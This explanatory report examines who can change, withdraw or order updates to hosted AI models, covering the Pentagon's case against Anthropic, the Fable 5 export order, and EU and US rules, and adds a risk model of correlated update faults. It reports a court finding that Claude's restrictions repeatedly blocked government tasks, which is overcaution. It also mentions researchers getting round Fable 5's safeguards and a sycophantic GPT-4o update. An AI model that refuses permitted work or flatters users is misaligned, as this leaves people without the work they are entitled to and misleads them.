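Dependence on undocumented behavior could be worse with a hosted model than with old software. The pension office's rule about widows is at least somewhere in the code, where a patient programmer can find it. If the bank's model has always treated a blank income field as a reason to ask for more documents, that behavior may not be written down anywhere, and even the provider can't simply read it off the weights. The bank can discover it only by looking at how the model handled real applications, so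 it needs to save a good range of requests and answers before the provider retires the model, after which the bank can no longer query it.

A fixed retirement date prevents a 20-year delay like the pension office's. A bank that has to change models every year or two also gets used to it and learns which prompts tend to break, whereas nobody now working at the pension office has ever replaced its main program. But the provider's date may come at a terrible time for the customer. In the spring of 2020, Wisconsin's old system paid many people months late. If a supplier had shut it down that April, before the state had a replacement, the state would have had no system for paying anyone.

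## Who may order, refuse or misuse an update

The provider of a hosted model usually decides when to change it, but customers and governments sometimes want to decide themselves. In 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic from military work, partly because the company could alter Claude. Separately, the government issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its newest model for everyone.

### Is a supplier that can change its model a security risk?

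The Pentagon phased out Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 25 September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the legal blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops doing its job.

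The government relied largely on a memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who had led the negotiations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also cited the company's question about Claude's role in the Venezuela operation.

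Anthropic replied that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". A copy of Claude on a classified network runs on machines that Anthropic's staff cannot log in to. The company had said in earlier filings that a new version could be installed there only if the government and its cloud supplier approved it.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, answered that Anthropic still shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the court also said Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. According to a Reuters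 story in Federal Times, the majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

Anthropic and the majority were partly discussing different dangers. If the Pentagon installs one version of a model and nobody outside can change it, the supplier cannot sabotage an operation in progress. But a year later the model will be out of date, and the supplier will still have some influence through its successor, which will refuse whatever the supplier has trained it to refuse. The Pentagon can test the successor before using it, though a test may miss a refusal that occurs only in one rare kind of operation.

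Any company that trains a model for the Pentagon has this influence, including the makers of ChatGPT and Grok. Anthropic differed from the others because it refused a contract term. The majority rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim on that basis, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for its refusal and not for its views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had openly told its customer what Claude would not do. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Her reading usefully distinguishes a supplier that states its limits from one that hides them, because a customer can plan around limits it knows about.

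A month earlier, on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled for Anthropic. She set aside a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law with a narrower definition of risk, and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record "slim". The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, but that they did not control its own review under the 2018 law.

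Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic's lawyer answered this concern at the appeal hearing in May, saying that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). That would have protected the Pentagon's own systems but would not have kept Claude out of its contractors' systems, and the majority accepted that checking every contractor's uses one by one would be slow and uncertain.

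On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the company received an export-control order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5,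 Claude Mythos 5*).

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence and that the order gave no details of the security concern. In later tests, Anthropic found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. Moonshot usually publishes its models' weights. If those tests were right, the order took from Fable 5's users an ability that was still available from other models. But this is Anthropic's account of its own model, and the government has not published its evidence.

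Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity.

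The episode shows that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn within hours, even under a law that was not written for the purpose. Such an order can also affect more people than it targets. The government had asked for a limit on foreign users, but Americans lost the model too. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had to find every place where their software might call it, including through an alias.

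### What the EU can order

The European Union's AI Act sets out in advance powers to have AI systems withdrawn or recalled. It defines withdrawal as any measure to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall aims at the "return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. The provider of a hosted model can do both by shutting off access.

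The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to judge borrowers. If a provider has reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules, the provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell the deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities. National authorities can also order corrective action and set a deadline of at most 15 working days.

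These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts. An ordinary chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so if one gave wrong advice about ibuprofen, the duty of corrective action probably would not apply unless the provider had marketed the chatbot for a medical purpose.

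Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had separate powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can ask a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that affects the EU as a whole, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the legal term is "request", the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, it can open a formal discussion in which the provider may offer its own remedy. A process like this might have led to Fable 5's new classifier without the 18 days offline, but the model would have kept running during the discussions.

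### Paying for a bad update, or for a missing one

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation but doesn't give officials a power. It covers products, including software, that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, including a software update or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A product counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer can supply updates for it.

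A hosted model is almost always within its provider's control. Suppose an update like GPT-4o's of April 2025 caused a user in France a medically recognised psychological injury in 2027. The provider could not escape liability by showing that the model had been safe at launch. It could also be liable if it left a known, dangerous fault in place for a year. The directive does not itself require anyone to issue updates, but a provider that fails to issue a necessary one may have to pay compensation for the harm that results.

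A model launched before the cut-off date may come under the directive later, because the directive's preamble treats a product as new when an update substantially modifies it. A large retraining in 2027 would probably count as a substantial modification, while a small change to the system prompt might not. The directive does not cover many of the losses that bad updates cause. People can claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but a bank whose loan software stopped working could not use the directive to recover lost business.

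### California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a report, covering matters such as their assessment of catastrophic risks, when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The law does not specify how large a modification has to be, so a developer could reasonably treat an update like GPT-4o's as too small to require a report.

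Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised changes to a model's weights count as critical safety incidents if they lead to death or injury. The unauthorised edit that made Grok talk about "white genocide" would not meet that definition, because it changed the prompt rather than the weights and nobody was reported hurt. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

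Neither law gives the state a general power to order a repair or withdrawal. California came closer in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a covered model that they controlled, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### Approving changes before anyone makes them

A regulator that has to approve each update can delay urgent repairs. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration can avoid this by approving a predetermined change control plan together with the device, a power Congress gave it in 2022. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

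A plan has three parts. The first lists the intended changes. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the software, and deliver the update. It also sets out the results the updated software must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

For example, a hypothetical program that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might have a plan that allows retraining on images from new scanners, provided the program still finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images and does no worse on any scanner it already supports. The company can release a retrained version that meets these conditions. Adding pneumonia detection would be outside the plan and require a new application.

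This works because the device has one purpose and the company can list most of the ways it could get worse. A general model has neither advantage. Suppose a plan requires a test for each of 200 kinds of behaviour and forbids any update that makes one of them worse. If each test has a 1% chance of failing a harmless update, and the tests are independent, a harmless update has an 87% chance of failing at least one. With two tests, the chance would be 2%. The regulator could get back to 2% with 200 tests by lowering the false alarm rate of each to 0.01%, but the tests would then miss many small, real losses.

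Testing against a plan also won't reveal problems the plan doesn't cover. If OpenAI had written a plan in March 2025 using the tests it then relied on, the April update to GPT-4o would probably have passed, because none of those tests measured sycophancy. Official approval might even have made it harder for the uneasy testers to object.

The idea suits some narrower changes better. A change to serving software is often supposed to make the model faster without altering its answers. The plan could require the new software to give nearly the same token probabilities as a slower reference version on a large set of requests and batch sizes. That test might have caught the fault that made Claude's servers drop the most likely token. A plan could also approve in advance a rollback to the last accepted version, so a provider would not need permission in an emergency. The idea might also work for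 changes to the weights of a model that a hospital uses for one task, where the hospital can say what a good answer is.

The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider defined at the first official assessment do not require a new assessment.

### What the rules can do about downloaded copies

Most of these rules depend on a company that can still change or switch off the model. The table shows how much effect they still have when people hold their own copies of open weights.

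| Rule | Main power after release | Copies of open weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US supply-chain law of 2018 | An agency can exclude a product from its systems and its contractors' work | Can ban their use in that work |
| US export controls | The government can require a licence before foreigners get access | Generally exempt freely published software |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Authorities can order correction, withdrawal or recall | Can order a known deployer in the EU to stop using one |
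| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | Can stop the developer offering the download, but cannot retrieve copies |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injured people can claim compensation | Can reach a company that sells a product built on one |
| California's SB 53 | The developer must report incidents and publish a report on a substantially modified version | No power over them |
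| FDA change plans | The manufacturer can make approved changes without a new application | Apply only if the copy is part of a medical device |

The Product Liability Directive is the hardest of these to apply to open weights. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect a hobbyist but perhaps not a large company that publishes weights to attract customers. Such a company can also supply a corrected version, so it may count as having control. But according to the preamble, a manufacturer should not be liable when an owner fails to install an update. Someone who substantially retrains a copy and sells the result can become its manufacturer and take on the liability.

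### Strong powers over a few providers

The case for strong powers is that a few companies serve most users, so an official who persuades or orders one of them to act can protect hundreds of millions of people in a day. No official could do that with thousands of owners, many of them unknown. Providers may also delay because they could lose customers by withdrawing a popular model, or because they disagree that a fault matters, as Google did with hidden instructions in Gemini. Someone else may then have to insist that they act. Anthropic itself said during the Fable 5 dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

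The case against such orders is that a mistaken one also affects every user. The Fable 5 order appears to have followed a single report. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the order to a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which sells access to Claude and also makes competing models. His concern may have been sincere and even correct. But when one call can lead to a model being withdrawn from all its users, much depends on who can get such a call answered.

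Officials could also use the update channel to change what a model does. During the contract dispute, the Pentagon threatened to make Anthropic comply by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production. Users would notice if a model were switched off, but they might never find out about an order to make it avoid a subject or favour one side of an argument, which could take effect through a few lines in the system prompt. An employee or a hacker with access to the prompt could make the same kind of change without an order, as someone at xAI did.

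Governments should probably have more power to stop a model than to change it. The law could make an emergency order expire after, say, 14 days unless a court renewed it, and could require officials to give the provider their evidence in writing. A public log of changes to prompts and filters would make orders harder to keep secret, and requiring two people to approve each change would make misuse by one employee less likely.

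These two powers are hard to separate, though. Fable 5 came back only after Anthropic made several promises about future models and added a classifier that the government helped design. The Pentagon excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to change its terms. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves other US companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A provider that knows officials can take its product away may make the change they want before they order it, and courts would then have no order to review.

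## Comparing one shared update channel with many

A simple model with illustrative numbers can show when one shared update channel is safer than many.

### A faulty update with one provider or ten

Suppose that *N* people use hosted models and that every provider releases one update on the same day. Each update has a probability *p* of being faulty, and a faulty one affects all of that provider's users for *D* days. Every user-day does the same amount of harm. With a single provider, the expected exposure per update is:

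Expected exposure = *p* × *N* × *D*

With 1 billion users, a 2% chance of a fault and four days to end it, that comes to 80 million user-days.

If *k* providers with the same *p* and *D* split the users equally, each has *N*/*k* users and an expected exposure of *pND*/*k*, so the total is still *pND*. Each fault affects fewer users, but faults happen more often.

| | One provider | Ten independent providers |
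| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected exposure, in user-days | 80 million | 80 million |
| Chance of at least one faulty update | 2% | 18% |
| Exposure from one fault, in user-days | 4 billion | 400 million |
| Standard deviation, in user-days | 560 million | 177 million |

If each provider releases five updates a year, the single provider has about a 10% chance of a fault that year, while the ten providers have a 64% chance of at least one fault among them. The two arrangements are equally good for someone who cares only about average harm, but ten providers are better for someone who fears a disaster.

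That preference depends on the providers' faults being independent. Let *r* be the correlation between faults at any two providers, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the two always fail together. Each provider's fault has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs of providers adds *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). Scaling the sum by each provider's share of the users gives:

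Variance with *k* providers = variance with one × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

For ten providers, the multiplier is 0.1 if *r* is 0, 0.55 if *r* is 0.5, and 1 if *r* is 1. Adding more providers can never bring it below *r*.

If one provider's update is faulty, a particular rival's is also faulty with probability *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). This is about 12% when *r* is 0.1 and 51% when *r* is 0.5, so even a moderate correlation means providers often fail together.

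Real providers also differ in size. If *r* is 0, the multiplier for unequal providers is the sum of their squared shares. Five providers with 50%, 30%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the users have a multiplier of 0.355, so they spread the risk slightly less well than three equal providers.

### Better testing, slower detection and larger disasters

A large provider may be able to afford better tests. If those tests halve its chance of a fault to 1%, its expected exposure falls to 40 million user-days, half that of the ten small providers. But a fault that gets past the tests still causes 4 billion user-days of exposure.

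Small providers may also notice faults later because they receive fewer complaints. Suppose a provider notices a fault after *E* user-days of exposure and needs *c* more days to diagnose it and roll back. Each of the *k* providers has to collect its own evidence, so the total expected exposure becomes *p*(*kE* + *cN*). If *E* is 100 million user-days and *c* is 3.9 days, the total is 80 million user-days with one provider and 98 million with ten. For a rarer fault that takes 1 billion user-days to notice, the totals are 98 million and 278 million. Pooling complaints would help only with faults that several providers share.

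We have assumed so far that a fault affecting ten times as many people does ten times as much harm, but it could do more. If one chatbot starts giving bad medical advice, its users can check with another, and pharmacists can handle the extra questions. Both may be impossible if every chatbot fails at once. Suppose, then, that harm rises with the square of the number of people affected at once.

| Correlation *r* | Expected harm with ten providers, compared with one | Fault rate at which one provider would do as well as the ten |
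| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12% | 0.24% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 0.59% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 2% |

If the small providers' faults are independent, the single provider must be more than eight times as reliable as they are to make up for its size. If *r* is 0.5, being about twice as reliable is enough. These figures assume that harm grows with the square of the number of people affected, which is only a guess. Harm could even grow more slowly than the number affected, because a fault that millions of people can see attracts attention quickly.

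### Repairing a flaw that everyone already has

An existing flaw has to be modeled separately, because every user has it at the start. If a provider's repair reaches all 1 billion users one day after it is ready, the exposure over that day is 1 billion user-days.

Suppose instead that people run separate copies and the unpatched share halves every 30 days. The mean delay is 30 / ln 2, or about 43 days, so the exposure is 43 billion user-days. If a fraction *f* of owners never update, the exposure after *T* days, once nearly everyone else has patched, is about:

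*N* × (*fT* + (1 − *f*) × 43)

When *f* is 5%, this comes to 59 billion user-days after one year and 132 billion after five. The total keeps rising until those owners stop using their copies.

If ten hosted providers each repaired the flaw within a day, they would match the single provider's 1 billion user-days. So the speed comes from hosting the model centrally and doesn't require everyone to use the same company.

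How well slow patching protects owners from a bad update depends on how fast they remove it. If owners install the update at the same slow rate and its maker withdraws it after four days, only 8.8% of them will have it. Their exposure in those four days is 179 million user-days, compared with 4 billion for a hosted service. But if they also take 43 days on average to replace the bad version, they add another 3.8 billion, and the total is 4 billion, the same as for the hosted service. If they replace it within a day, the total is only about 270 million.

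Even with such careful owners, central updating usually does better than separate copies in this model. Suppose a hosted service releases 50 updates. Each repairs a flaw that everyone has, and one also introduces a new fault. Separate copies do better only if a day of the new fault is more than about 570 times as harmful as a day of an old flaw. If only one of the 50 updates repairs a flaw and the rest add features, the threshold falls to 11 times.

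### The dispute over software monoculture

The security researchers Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues warned in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft's dominance of personal computers endangered whole societies. Because nearly all computers had the same flaws, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) could use each computer it infected to attack others. Spare machines protect against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that works on them too. Geer and colleagues concluded that the risk grows faster than the number of machines. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or critical industry.

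In the model's terms, they assumed that *r* is close to 1 among copies of the same program and that harm grows faster than the number affected. They expected the 50% limit to remove the danger of monoculture, but in the model two equal, independent systems only halve the variance, and a fault in either still affects half the users.

They also noted that many home users never install patches and that operators of critical systems are afraid to. When the Slammer worm struck, a patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for six months. A hosted service avoids this problem because the provider applies each fix for every user.

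Critics replied that variety is expensive and hard to obtain. In the printed debate *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets to save money, although a design defect could then ground every plane. Bradner (2004) agreed that with ten suppliers who shared no code, one flaw would put only about 10% of an organisation's machines at risk. But Bradner thought it nearly impossible to find more than three suppliers of personal computer operating systems.

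Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later found flaws in their argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he observed that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same software still had different settings and defences. So *r* can be well below 1 among separately managed copies. He also argued that one system run by experts can be much safer than two run by less skilled people, which means a lower *p*. Adding a second system can also give attackers another way in, because a network is about as secure as its weakest part.

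The effect of shared software also depends on the kind of fault. The US Air Force planned to give its staff nearly identical desktop software. According to the report of a workshop for the Air Force, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), a single configuration designed by experts would prevent many attacks that exploit careless settings, but it would make attacks on flaws in the software itself more dangerous.

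The report recommended going ahead while adding small random differences between copies, such as where each one stores data in memory. An attack written for one copy would then often just crash another. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defended this combination. A hosted-model provider could similarly lower *r* within its own service by keeping some users on an earlier version or running different serving software in different places.

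### When a shared algorithm works as intended

A shared system can also do harm when it is working correctly. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than the staff. They proved that, under two conditions, there is always some such algorithm that each firm would choose whatever its rival did, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

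This happens because the firm that hires later gets the runner-up from the same imperfect list, while a separate ranking would have given it a new assessment of every candidate. One condition for this result is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each list's top candidate is better on average than its second. The other is that the later firm does better when the firm before it ranked candidates less accurately.

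Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. In the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings, each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for staff and 0.46 for the algorithm. Staff then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%.

| | Value each firm can expect |
| --- | --- |
| Both use their own staff | 6.21 |
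| One uses the algorithm | 6.38 for that firm, 6.14 for its rival |
| Both use the algorithm | 6.18 |

Each firm gains by adopting the algorithm, but when both do, both end up slightly worse off than before. Here *r* is 1 by design, since both firms use the same list. The exposure model's rule that splitting leaves average harm unchanged does not hold here, because the firms compete for the same people. Two users asking about ibuprofen do not compete, so this result applies less to them.

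The loss in the example is only about 0.5%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derived a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that shared algorithms did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, also reject the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people remain jobless whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms provide more information, but note that one service could combine several models and do at least as well, if that proves practical. They add that bias may be easier to detect in a single algorithm, which would shorten *D*.

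### How often different models make the same mistakes

Recent studies have measured how often models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend, so *r* for wrong answers may rise as models improve.

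Other studies report correlations that can be used directly in the formula. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared answers to test questions, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts. The last column below shows how many independent providers would spread risk as well as ten equal providers with each average correlation, calculated as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is 10 and *r* is the average correlation.

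| Models compared | Average *r* | Ten providers would be worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five open-weight models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 15 models on two sets of questions (Chen) | 0.38–0.46 | 1.9–2.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.3 |

Choosing very different models helps. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the average correlation between a leading commercial model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 within one group of models but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. Results also depend heavily on the task.

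Asking several chatbots may not protect a user from errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model 90.5%.

Groups of providers with the same average correlation can also differ in how often they all fail at once. If ten providers form five independent pairs, and the two in each pair always fail together, the average *r* is 0.11 and all ten almost never fail at once. A rare cause that affects all ten could produce the same average but make them all fail about once in 440 updates. Chen found signs of such common causes in a test of 67 models. All of them failed the same 5.2% of maths problems, compared with the 2.3% expected from their pairwise correlations.

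*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) showed that some measured correlations between models shrink or reverse once the calculation allows for some questions being harder than others. The result also depends on which models the researchers include. This matters for deciding whether models are unusually alike, but it matters less to users, who get the same wrong answer whether the models are alike or the question is hard.

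The larger problem is that these studies measure the correlation between wrong answers, while the exposure model depends on the correlation between faulty *updates*. If every model wrongly says that a drug is safe, they share that flaw before any new update. Nobody appears to have measured the correlation between faulty updates, but it is probably much lower, because these faults often start inside one company, as with Anthropic's removal of a workaround or the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt. It is unlikely to be zero, because providers share some chips and cloud services and many of them train on human approval.

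Experiments with separately written programs offer a rough comparison. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write the same missile-defence program without discussing it. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. About half the faults involved more than one program, often because the students had misunderstood the same difficult piece of geometry.

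Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. They found 429 joint failures, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Letting three programs vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Separate work can therefore reduce risk even when its faults are correlated, but most people who use a chatbot consult only one, so they have no other answers to compare.

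### Which inputs could reverse the result

The number of users is fairly well known, but most of the other inputs are rough.

| Input | Value in the model | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault probability, *p* | 2% | A guess |
| Duration, *D* | 4 days | Close to GPT-4o's, but known faults lasted from hours to months |
| Correlation of update faults, *r* | 0 to 1 | Unmeasured; wrong answers often give 0.2–0.8 |
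| Time for the unpatched share to halve | 30 days | A guess between about 4 days for Chrome and 53 for Opera in the 2009 browser data |
| Owners who never update | 5% | A guess; 3% of popular sites still had Heartbleed after almost two months |
| Harm from each user-day | Equal | A guess |

The fault probability, *p*, is especially uncertain. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and rolled one back. If those five updates were a random sample, one rollback would be compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 70%. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents by cause, and *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents at Microsoft. To estimate *p*, researchers would also need to know how many updates caused no incident.

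One provider and ten tie on average exposure only because they have the same *p* and *D* in the model. Otherwise, the option with the lower *p* × *D* has the lower average exposure, and a twofold difference in testing or detection is easy to imagine. Ten providers' advantage in avoiding a disaster is harder to overturn, but it disappears if *r* is close to 1, and a single provider that is reliable enough can outweigh it.

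Central repair does better than separate patching across a wide range of assumed values. If separate copies updated automatically as fast as Chrome does, their mean delay would fall from 43 days to about six, and central repair's advantage would be much smaller. Separate copies could then do better if serious flaws were rare, bad updates were especially harmful, and owners removed those updates quickly.
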